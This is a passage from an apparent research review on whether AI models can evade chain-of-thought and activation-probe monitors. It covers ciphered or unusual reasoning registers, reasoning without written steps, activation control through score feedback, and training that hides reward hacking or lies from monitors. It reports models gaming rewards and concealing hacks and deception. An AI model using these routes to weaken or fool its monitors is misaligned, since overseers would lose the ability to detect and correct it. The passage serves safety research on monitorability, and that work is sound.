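This is evidence that some of the text after the cut was useful. But a cut also removes any sound reasoning that came later, and it makes the model answer from half-finished text, which it may rarely have seen in training. Cutting legible reasoning at the same points would show how much of the loss comes from stopping early.

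Jozdien, the LessWrong user who wrote the study, favours an explanation between those in the first two rows of the table. In a reply to 1a3orn, Jozdien suggests that the odd tokens aren't part of the reasoning itself but that the model has come to rely on them, perhaps as cues for the next useful step. Removing them entirely should then make performance worse, "though not much worse". A fall of 53% is larger than that, so under this explanation most of it would have to come from the other things the cut removed. The filler test in the last column would help check this, because it keeps the length and the later reasoning.

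### Keeping to one language, or using an unfamiliar one

DeepSeek tested whether training R1 to keep its reasoning in one language made it perform worse. It rewarded the model for the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language, and compared results with and without this reward. With the reward, DeepSeek found "a slight degradation in the model's performance". Mixing languages therefore seems to have given the model a small advantage at most, and possibly none, because adding a second reward can also make training less effective at improving accuracy.

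It is less clear how much accuracy models lose when they have to reason in a language they know poorly. Datta and colleagues measured a steep loss in Bengali, but the questions were in Bengali too, so the models may have had trouble reading them or recalling the facts. A model that received an English question and only wrote its reasoning in Bengali might lose much less. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found that accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when models reason in ciphered text.

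How a model comes to use unusual wording probably affects how much accuracy it loses. When the wording emerges during outcome-based training, it persists only if the attempts containing it produce right answers often enough, so wording that badly damages the reasoning should tend to disappear. Wording that a model adopts suddenly has not gone through this selection. The second condition for defeating a monitor, that the model can still reason well, is therefore easier to meet with a gradually acquired shorthand than with a sudden switch to something unfamiliar.

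### Solving problems without visible reasoning

All these costs depend on how much the model relies on its written reasoning, and newer models rely on it less. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

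In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve took students about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds a similar figure using a wider range of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Astra's was probably 15–40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

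The estimate is rough because Astra answered at least 98% of questions correctly on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On the short-answer tasks, this lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes.

The horizon also says little about reliability. The researchers fitted a curve that can be written as

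P(success) = σ(−0.554 · ln(t / 18.7)),

where t is the human time in minutes and σ is the same function that a linear probe uses. At t = 18.7 this gives 50%. To reach 80%, t has to fall to about 1.5 minutes. A model that had to get several long steps right in a row without writing anything down would still fail often.

The trend will probably continue, because it seems to accompany general improvements in models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text could do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of the link with perplexity, and cites a news report that Astra is a looped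 transformer, which runs the same layers more than once for each token.

Astra's written reasoning has become less informative too. OpenAI's documentation for the model, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs".

A model loses less accuracy by writing uninformative text on problems it can solve without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved 39% of one set of competition maths problems that way, so replacing useful reasoning with useless text could lower its accuracy by up to 61 percentage points. Astra solved 77%, so it could lose at most 23 points. With 500 counting tokens it solved about 89%, which reduces the maximum loss to 11 points. On such problems, a model like Astra could write in a register it handles badly, or write nothing of substance, and still usually get the answer. On Sudoku, Astra solved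 only 31% of the puzzles without reasoning, against 25% for GPT-5.5, so useful written steps could still improve accuracy substantially.

### What remains in the activations

A model that solves a problem without writing out the steps still has to compute the answer in its layers, so its activations may be informative even when a human reader can learn nothing from the text. When the reply is a single token, a monitor can still read the activations at that token and at the tokens of the question.

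Fang and Marks trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a simple letter-substitution cipher and its answers in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning from activations alone using the logit lens, with encouraging results. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into token probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies after its last layer.

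On 50 questions about US state capitals, the most likely tokens in the later middle layers were often the English words the model was about to write in cipher. The match was best around layer 58. The researchers recovered much of the original reasoning by keeping only the tokens the lens scored highly and having a small language model turn them into sentences.

The training may have made the reasoning easier to recover than it would be in practice. Fang and Marks translated the model's own English reasoning into the cipher word for word and changed the model only lightly. The model could therefore keep thinking in English and convert the words at the end. Reinforcement learning might produce language with no simple relation to English. Also, the logit lens recovers words, whereas a deception probe has to detect whether the model is misleading someone.

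Shorter and emptier reasoning could also be harder for probes to classify. It provides fewer activations to pool, and the patterns a probe learned from written-out plans may be mostly missing. In the experiment with models that had never put their behaviour into words, the sandbagging probe performed at about chance. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their eventual output, which helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. Probes may therefore do worse when the reasoning is uninformative.

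None of these studies measures how well a probe works on illegible or mixed-language reasoning that a model produced without being trained or told to write that way. Boppana and colleagues came close by running probes on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about hard science questions, where illegible passages should be most common. But they compared easy questions with hard ones, which doesn't show whether the probes did worse on illegible passages.

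The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could sort R1's reasoning on equally difficult questions into legible and illegible passages, then compare the catch rates and false-positive rates of a frozen probe and a retrained one on each set of passages.

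## Can a model aim its wording at a monitor?

Most of the odd wording that reasoning models have produced so far looks accidental. To aim its wording at a monitor, a model would have to deliberately control how it writes its reasoning and find out which wording lowers the monitor's score. It could also leave the text as it is and change its activations directly, an ability called activation control.

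A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that can write its reasoning in capitals on request may have no information about how capitals affect a probe. Researchers have tested the abilities separately, with very different results.

### Following instructions about the reasoning

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of 14,076 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought. Some instructions forbid something, such as the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem. Others require an addition, such as a given word in every sentence, or a style, such as lowercase letters only. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction. The style instructions are the most relevant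 to activation monitors because they require the model to change register while solving the problem.

The 13 models in the study scored only 0.1% to 15.4%, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a summary by members of the team. The models seemed to understand the instructions. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking one, then kept breaking it. They controlled their final answers much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 61.9% of the time there, compared with 2.7% in its reasoning.

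Models had less control over their wording on harder problems, in longer reasoning and after more reinforcement learning. One small OLMo model's score fell by more than 90% during this training. Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised scores by at most four percentage points. An automatic search found prompts that raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

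The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model for which OpenAI published such a figure, controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. Six months after the study, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared three models on chains of thought of similar length, because shorter ones are easier to control. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The increase was consistent across three sets of questions and eight kinds of instruction.

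One instruction was to alternate capital and small letters without mentioning the rule. On a physics question, GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the instruction and didn't follow it, while GPT-5.6 Sol ended up writing mostly symbols. Astra began with "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY" and kept the pattern throughout the calculation. All three models answered correctly. In David and colleagues' tests, typos that included stray capitals weakened frozen probes. Astra can produce broadly similar text on request and still solve the problem.

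OpenAI is still investigating why control grew during reinforcement learning in Astra, when it had not grown much in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It also found that control rose together with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The two may well be linked, since a model that depends less on its written steps has more freedom in how it writes them. Chen and colleagues had also found that reasoning was harder to control when the model needed it to reach the answer.

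CoT-Control only measures whether a model can follow an explicit request. The instruction specifies the wording, so the model doesn't have to work out what effect that wording has. Astra came closer to a deliberate choice in one evaluation, where telling it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Its writing then depended on information about the monitor, which is part of choosing a register. But this monitor read text, and writing less gives a text monitor less to read. To target an activation monitor, Astra would have to predict how its wording affects its activations.

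### Can a model control a score it can see?

In neurofeedback, people can learn to change their own brain activity by watching a measurement of it, even if nobody explains what the measurement means. Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2025. They showed a model sentences, each with a label that a probe had computed from the model's activations, such as 1 for morally good and 0 for morally bad. They then asked the model for a new sentence with a given label. The probe's output moved in the requested direction, and the researchers concluded that models can control their activations.

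Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) disputed this conclusion in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. If the sentences with label 1 describe kindness and those with label 0 describe cruelty, any reader can see the pattern and write another sentence about kindness. The activations change because the text changes, so the model needs no special access to them. In another version of the experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence. Aoki and colleagues objected that the model might still have planned a kind or cruel reply, and that traces of the plan could appear in the activations at the fixed sentence.

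Their own experiment left out the examples. Four models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each repetition they saw a score from 0 to 100 with no explanation of what it measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. A higher probe output raised the score in some sessions and lowered it in others. A model that had learned to control its activations should have raised the probe output in the first kind of session and lowered it in the second.

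The difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, but it was always small, at less than half a standard deviation. Half of the comparisons used the model's answer when asked to judge the sentence, rather than its activations. Of the 40 comparisons for sentiment, 24 were significant, compared with only 8 of the 40 for truth. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models had no reliable control.

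The sentiment results might not reflect control by the model. Sentiment scores rose over the session under every kind of feedback, including random numbers, so sessions that rewarded positive sentiment would have tended to display higher scores. A series of high scores reads like praise, and that alone might make the activations look more positive.

The experiment showed that models had little control when the text was fixed, but it did not settle how they had succeeded when they could write their own sentences.

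### The feedback sessions

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) addressed this by separating two roles. The writer is the model that writes the sentences and sees their scores, and the subject is the model whose activations produce those scores. A model that plays both roles might benefit from access to its own activations, while a separate writer can learn only from the sentences and scores in the conversation.

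In each session, the researchers told the writer to make the score as high or as low as possible. They supplied the first sentence, ran it through the subject and showed the writer the score. The writer then produced a sentence of 10 to 20 words, saw its score and tried again, until the session reached 20 turns. The five writers were models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and each wrote for all five subjects. In half the sessions, the instructions described how the researchers computed the score.

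A sentiment score would be too easy, because any writer can produce a more cheerful sentence. Baldelli and colleagues therefore used 42 scores, which they call readouts, and designed most of them to be hard to guess from the text:

- Six used probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness, each at two depths in the model.
- Twelve used partly random directions, chosen from among those along which ordinary sentences vary less.
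- Twelve used directions in the part of the activations that a separate language model couldn't reconstruct from the sentence.
- Twelve described the path that the activations follow from token to token, such as how sharply it turns.

For the first three groups, the readout of a sentence with L tokens is

readout = (1/L) · Σ cos(hⱼ − μ, v),

where hⱼ is the activation at token j, μ is the average activation over 20,000 ordinary sentences and v is the chosen direction. The cosine is 1 when hⱼ − μ points along v and 0 when it is perpendicular to v. The researchers rescaled every readout so that the median was 50 and the middle 98% of ordinary sentences covered 100 points.

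These scores can look arbitrary to the writer. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a sentence about secrets hidden in an ancient library, which scored 78. Its next sentence, about a glowing artefact that whispered ancient secrets, scored 21.

### Measuring control

Readouts can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the feedback, for instance because the conversation gets longer. For each real session, the researchers therefore ran one or more control sessions with the same instructions but with random numbers from 0 to 100 in place of the scores. They then calculated

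control effect = average readout with real scores − average readout with random scores.

This still doesn't isolate control. Real scores are correlated from turn to turn, while random ones aren't, and this difference could push the readout in the same direction whatever the model's instructions. The main measure for the fixed-sentence tests, the objective difference, removes any such shared push:

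objective difference = control effect when told to raise the score − control effect when told to lower it.

Suppose the control effect is +5 points when the model is told to raise the score and +3 when it is told to lower it. Something other than the objective is raising the readout in both cases. The objective difference, the part that depends on the instruction, is 2 points.

### Does it help to write for yourself?

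When models could write freely, Gemma-4-31B moved its own readouts 24 points in the instructed direction by turn 20, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero.

An effect of 24 points is large. If readouts of ordinary sentences follow a bell curve, it is slightly more than one standard deviation, which is about 21 points. The probe in the earlier example catches 95% of deceptive replies. If their scores fell by the same number of standard deviations, it would catch about 71%.

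But outside writers of similar skill did about as well. To compare them fairly, Baldelli and colleagues assumed that the size of the effect depends on the writer's skill and on how easily the subject's readouts move:

expected effect = m + a(writer) + b(subject).

Here m is the average effect over the 20 pairs in which writer and subject are different models, and a and b are adjustments for each model. Suppose m is 5 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 15, and its readouts move 2 points more than average. The predicted effect when it writes for itself is then 22 points, even if it has no access to its activations. An effect well above this would be evidence that such access helps. None of the five models did significantly better than predicted.

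The choice of sentences explains at least a large part of the effect. If Gemma and Qwen had instead changed how they processed sentences, whoever wrote them, their readouts should also have moved when other models were writing. But when Mistral and OLMo wrote, no subject's readouts moved, including those of Gemma and Qwen.

This supports Aoki and colleagues' suspicion about the original result. A model can move a score computed from its activations, even an obscure one, by learning from the conversation which sentences score well. The comparison covered only five models, so it could easily have missed an advantage of one or two points from a model's access to its own activations. It also didn't directly repeat Li Ji-An and colleagues' experiment, which used labelled examples instead of a running score.

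This is only partly reassuring for activation monitoring, because a model that can see a monitor's scores may be able to learn which wording lowers them without insight into its own activations. A developer can prevent this by keeping the scores hidden. The model might still notice when a monitor blocks one of its actions, but that gives it much less information than a score after every sentence.

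### Changing the activations but not the text

The same sentence can produce different activations in different conversations, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. So a model could, in principle, process a sentence differently when its context shows that its last score was too low.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues ran 30-turn sessions in which they inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on every turn. The model wrote nothing, so it couldn't affect the score by choosing its words. Three of ten models still showed an objective difference in the instructed direction. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B at only 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within the first few turns and was the same whether or not the instructions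 explained the score.

So there is some activation control, but it is very weak. Even if Qwen3.5-27B could use all 1.8 points to lower its score, the score would drop by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the bell-curve example, the catch rate would fall from about 95% to 94%.

### Thinking about bread

Models have much more control when the instruction names what they should think about. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 open models to copy a neutral sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread. To find a direction for bread, they took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far the activations lay along this direction while the model copied the sentence. Most of their results use

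d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it.

Nearly all the models could strengthen a concept on request. When told to think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, most could also adjust its strength in roughly the right order. They had some ability to place it at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, but none could confine it to a chosen layer.

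The researchers combined six measures into a controllability score from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest models in the study. They had no apparent link to model size, and newer models in most families scored lower. The top score is closer to the practical maximum than it looks, because the score is based on a geometric mean. A model with no ability to target a layer or suppress a concept would get only about 0.59, even with perfect results on the other four measures.

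Suppression is the most relevant measure for a monitor. When told not to think about bread, most models lowered the concept only to about its level when the prompt didn't mention bread. The main exception, Gemma 4 31B, went 1.45 standard deviations below this baseline, and no other model went more than 0.56 below it. Several kinds of monitor also detected a concept much less often when the model was told not to think about it than when it was told to.

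This doesn't show that a model could hide a deceptive plan in the same way. A model copying a sentence about a bus doesn't need to think about bread, so it can drop the concept without affecting the task, but a model carrying out a plan has to keep using that plan. Kowalski and colleagues also note that deception may have a more distributed representation than a concrete concept such as bread, which could make it harder to control.

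### Control, or just a representation of the instruction?

These results may not show control at all. To follow an instruction to think about bread at intensity 3, a model has to represent the topic and the number, and the measurement might pick up only that representation. Likewise, an instruction to avoid thinking about bread might produce a representation of "avoid bread" along a different direction. The concept would then seem to vanish from the original direction, although another probe could still find it.

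If an instruction reliably changes a model's activations, a monitor has to work despite the change, so the cause may matter little in practice. But the main limitation is still that the instruction names the concept and asks the model to think about it or not. A model evading a monitor would have to make the change without being asked, as part of pursuing some other goal.

The text wasn't perfectly constant either, because the researchers accepted any copy at least 85% similar to the original. A sentence with the word "bread" added could have passed, which might have inflated the results of models that copied carelessly.

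The models also rank very differently in the two studies. Qwen3.6-27B had the second-largest effect in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence test, but the third-lowest controllability score in Kowalski and colleagues' study. Qwen3.5-9B had the third-highest controllability score but showed no clear effect with the fixed sentence. Strengthening a named concept on request and finding an unknown direction from scores therefore seem to be different abilities, so a developer would need to test for both.

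Ordinary training may improve a model's control over its activations. In two OLMo models, the controllability score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training targeted it. A model can also keep this control while doing more demanding work. Gemma 3 27B could strengthen a concept while factoring polynomials without losing accuracy. On the hardest problems, of which it solved only 11%, the effect was no longer clearly above zero.

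### Six safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence test with probes more like those a developer might use. For each of eight models, they trained six monitors, one each for falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. They chose sentences that already scored fairly high. In one example for the deception monitor, a pet-shop salesperson assures a customer that an unhealthy breed of dog lives a long time.

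On average across the six monitors, no model lowered the scores as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a lasting difference in the right direction between instructions to raise the scores and instructions to lower them. This difference was about one point, came from raising the scores, and appeared only when the instructions didn't explain what the score measured. Instructions that named the concept and asked for a low score often raised it instead, possibly because mentioning deception made the models represent it more strongly.

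In a second version, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before the fixed sentence on each of ten turns. When the researchers averaged over the monitors, no model had a lasting positive effect, although the results were noisy. The objective difference for Qwen3.5-27B reached 5 points in the early turns but was negative from turn 7 onward. On the truthfulness monitor alone, the same model had a lasting effect when the score was unexplained. But this was one of 96 combinations of model, monitor and type of instruction, so a few apparent successes could easily have occurred by chance.

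The models' failure to lower the scores is encouraging, but the test had several weaknesses. The deception monitors were not very accurate, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.82. Most of the models wrote very little reasoning. The median was 20 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B and 372 for Qwen3.5-27B, and only Qwen3.5-9B, which often ran out of space, wrote more. In a preliminary check of six of the models, an AI judge found them willing to attempt the task in 86% of cases, so some failures may be due to a lack of effort. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and larger or newer models might do better.

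### Scores that drift on their own

The largest changes in the monitor experiments were unrelated to the objective. A monitor's score for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the model saw real or random scores. Aoki and colleagues had similarly found that sentiment scores rose even under random feedback.

By turn 20, the same sentence followed 19 earlier copies of itself and 19 scores, all of which could affect the activations through attention. The monitors' training data contained no conversations like this.

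The objective difference cancels out the drift, but a deployed monitor doesn't have this correction. It could miss a false statement late in a conversation that it would have flagged on the first turn if scores drift down, or it may start to flag harmless replies if they drift up.

If the drift is only a calibration failure, a developer could adjust the threshold as the conversation gets longer. We can't tell from the experiments whether separability also fell, because they used only sentences with scores of at least 40.

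Repeating one sentence 20 times is artificial, and ordinary conversations might cause less drift. Still, the context moved the scores by tens of points, while the one model with lasting control over the monitors moved them by about one point. This suggests that accidental shifts are currently a bigger problem for monitors than activation control. AI agents can produce long, repetitive transcripts, so developers should test monitors on late turns as well as early ones.

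### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a model that chooses the register of its reasoning while a safety probe monitors that reasoning.

| Experiment | Can the model choose the wording? | Does the content have to stay the same? | Does a safety monitor read that text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Control | Yes | Mostly, since the model has to solve a problem | No |
| Baldelli and colleagues, free writing | Yes | No | No |
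| Baldelli and colleagues, fixed sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Baldelli and colleagues, monitors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baldelli and colleagues, monitors with reasoning | In the reasoning | Only in the final sentence | Only the final sentence |
| Kowalski and colleagues | No | Yes | No, only probes for concepts such as bread |

In the free-writing experiment, the writers could change the subject as well as the wording, so much of Gemma's 24-point effect may have come from changes of subject. A model that needs to reason about a harmful plan can't switch to another topic. The experiment also didn't use the six safety monitors. Six of its readouts came from simpler probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness, but most of the others had no obvious meaning.

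The monitor experiment with reasoning came closest to the missing test, but the monitor scored only the fixed sentence after the reasoning. The wording of the reasoning could therefore affect the score only through attention, and we don't know how the reasoning itself would have scored.

The way Baldelli and colleagues measured control also excludes anything a model could achieve just from knowing about the monitor, because they subtracted the results with random scores from the results with real ones. If the instructions say that the score measures positive sentiment, and the model writes cheerful sentences from the start, it will do so with both kinds of score, and the subtraction will remove the effect. This makes sense in a study of feedback, but a deployed model would usually see no scores and would have to rely on whatever its instructions or training data say about the monitor.

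A direct test would use problems that a model can't solve without written reasoning and run a frozen safety probe on that reasoning. A separate check would confirm that the content stayed the same when the wording changed. Researchers could then compare the probe's catch rate when the model has no information about the monitor, when it has some, and when it also sees the monitor's scores.

Current evidence suggests that a model's success would depend heavily on whether it could see the monitor's scores. GPT-6 Astra can already keep up an odd style throughout a correct calculation, and much smaller models can use scores to learn which sentences change an obscure readout. Kumar's experiments show that a change of style can defeat a probe trained on narrow data. A capable model that could see such a probe's scores might therefore find wording that weakens the probe. No experiment has yet shown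 that a model can do this without seeing the scores, or against a probe trained on varied text.

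## Could training teach a model to disguise its reasoning?

A deployed model usually can't see its monitor's scores, so it has little information to help it choose wording that evades the monitor. But if a developer lowers the reward during training whenever a monitor raises an alarm, training favours wording that lowers that monitor's scores, even if the model has no information about the monitor.

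### How selection would work

Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly or take a shortcut that passes the tests without doing the work. A successful attempt earns 1 point, and the developer deducts p points if a probe flags the reasoning. The honest method succeeds with probability h. The shortcut always succeeds, but the probe catches it with probability c. Leaving false alarms aside, the average rewards are

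honest attempt = h

shortcut = 1 − p·c

so the shortcut pays better whenever c is below (1 − h)/p.

Suppose a hard task has h = 0.2 and p = 1. In ordinary prose the probe catches 95% of shortcuts, so a shortcut averages only 0.05 points and training favours honest attempts, which average 0.2. In a register that cuts the catch rate to 75%, as in the earlier bell-curve example, a shortcut averages 0.25 points, so training favours cheating in that register. On an easier task with h = 0.6, training would still favour honest attempts. It would also favour them on the hard task if the developer doubled the penalty, unless the register cut the catch rate below 40%.

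Training can favour an unusual register only if the model sometimes uses it, but some models already drift into odd wording even without a monitor. Training can then quickly make a rare register common. If each update raises the odds of the register by 1%, its use grows from one attempt in a thousand to about half of all attempts in 700 updates.

False alarms could spread the unusual register further. If the register lowers every score by one standard deviation, a harmless attempt's chance of a false alarm falls from 1% to about 0.04%. That gain is small, but if only one attempt in a thousand is harmful, the harmless ones account for about 98% of the training pressure towards the register. The model would end up writing oddly almost everywhere, and the developer would almost certainly notice. A register that lowers only the scores of harmful attempts is more worrying, because harmless attempts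 gain nothing from it and the model could use it only in harmful ones.

### Rewarding, choosing or only observing

So far the probe has been part of the reward. A developer could instead use it to decide which finished models to keep, or only to observe them. To compare these uses, suppose a training recipe has a 50% chance of producing an honest model, a 40% chance of producing a deceptive model that the probe detects, and a 10% chance of producing a deceptive model that the probe misses.

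A developer who only observes doesn't change these odds, and can stop when the probe flags the model. A developer who discards every flagged model and trains a new one from scratch will eventually get a model that passes. That model has a 50/60, or 83%, chance of being honest, but the chance of undetected deception rises from 10% to 17%.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* applies the same reasoning to training that only removes the models a monitor catches. The essay finds that this makes aligned models more likely, but also "strong schemers", which the monitor misses. On those assumptions, it concludes that developers concerned about existential risk should almost never train this way. It adds that the calculation leaves out the main hope for such training, which is that it could generalise and make a model honest.

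If the reward penalises alarms, training changes a flagged model instead of discarding it. The model may become honest, or it may stay dishonest and just stop setting off the alarm.

| Use of the probe | Honest | Deceptive, undetected | Deceptive, detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Discard flagged models and retrain | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Penalise alarms; 90% of flagged models become honest | 86% | 14% | 0% |
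| Penalise alarms; half of flagged models become honest | 70% | 30% | 0% |

In this example, the penalty does better than discarding models only if it makes more than 83% of the flagged ones honest. That is a demanding standard, but discarding models is less practical than it looks in the table. A large training run costs too much to repeat often. Developers also adjust each run based on what the monitor found in the previous one, so the runs aren't independent. Over many rounds, these adjustments could select for training recipes that evade the probe.

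### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers have more experience with monitors that read text. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its chain of thought showed a plan to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the bad behaviour continued, but the chain of thought changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

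OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that read the model's output but not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this can still lead to disguised reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Also, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that came before it. A probe that scored only the answer could shape the reasoning in the same two ways.

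Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

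In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

The model still mentioned most of its hacks. If the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459, while hacks the model mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. That 10% drop is much smaller than the 61% drop in hacking terms. The model may have discussed each hack more briefly, or used words that Google's count didn't include.

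Both cases show that a penalty on reasoning can hide misbehaviour without stopping it. The Google model mostly seems to have left things out, and neither company reported a switch to strange syntax or another language, so the cases aren't evidence that models adopt unusual language. Because the monitors read text, the cases also don't show whether a probe would have failed. In the experiment mentioned earlier where models learned to fool a text monitor, probes on the reasoning tokens kept a high catch rate.

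Anthropic made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6.

Ordinary tests could miss the effects of such mistakes. OpenAI used its faulty grader in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In its review of the incident, Redwood Research imagines a model that reveals misaligned goals in 0.1% of its chains of thought and gets a lower reward when the faulty grader sees them. This would happen in only about 15 attempts per million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while its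 average monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood thinks OpenAI may already have ruled this out by reading enough of the reasoning.

### Lie detectors that read activations

Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, studied what happens when activation probes influence training. They used 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. A simulated cheap labeller preferred the deceptive reply, but whenever the probe flagged a reply, a simulated expert who preferred the truthful one labelled the example instead. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had no other role in training.

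The results depended heavily on what share of lies the probe caught during labelling. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to each question and learns from their scores, models were mostly honest when the probe caught a high share of lies. When it caught less than about 75%, they lied more than 85% of the time.

Under the labelling rule, an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beat it 12% of the time. If a model lied without regard to the probe and the probe caught 70% of its lies, lying would win only about 30% of comparisons. It would win more than half only if the probe caught fewer than 38%. Models that lied in most of their replies had therefore learned to produce the kinds of lies the probe missed. DPO, which trains on pairs of replies written in advance, gives a model much less chance to discover such lies,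 and it kept deception below 25% for realistic catch rates.

This is closely related to self-induced shift. Cundy and Gleave ran the probe on the original model's activations even when they tested the trained model's replies, so the trained model could lower its scores only by writing different text. But it could change the content of a lie as well as its wording, for example by leaving out a fact instead of denying it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the register contributed. The probe relied partly on the syntax of the replies.

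The failure was partly due to where the probe's threshold was set. With a probe that caught only 57% of lies during labelling, 93% of the trained model's replies were lies, and almost all of them scored below the threshold. Many of these lies still scored well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

### Larger models and mismatched data

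In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. When the probe caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decrease was reliable for Llama when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, but for Qwen it was clear only at higher catch rates.

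The probe caught 99%, yet 14% of replies were undetected lies, because the two figures use different thresholds. To compare all the models fairly, the researchers measured undetected lies at a fixed, very high threshold, which flags fewer replies than the one they used for labelling at this setting. The lower labelling threshold would probably have flagged some of the 14%.

Larger models did better partly because they started out more honest. Before reinforcement learning, the larger reference models produced fewer undetected lies, and that starting rate predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference for such lies. The trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show that larger models are less able to find a probe's weaknesses.

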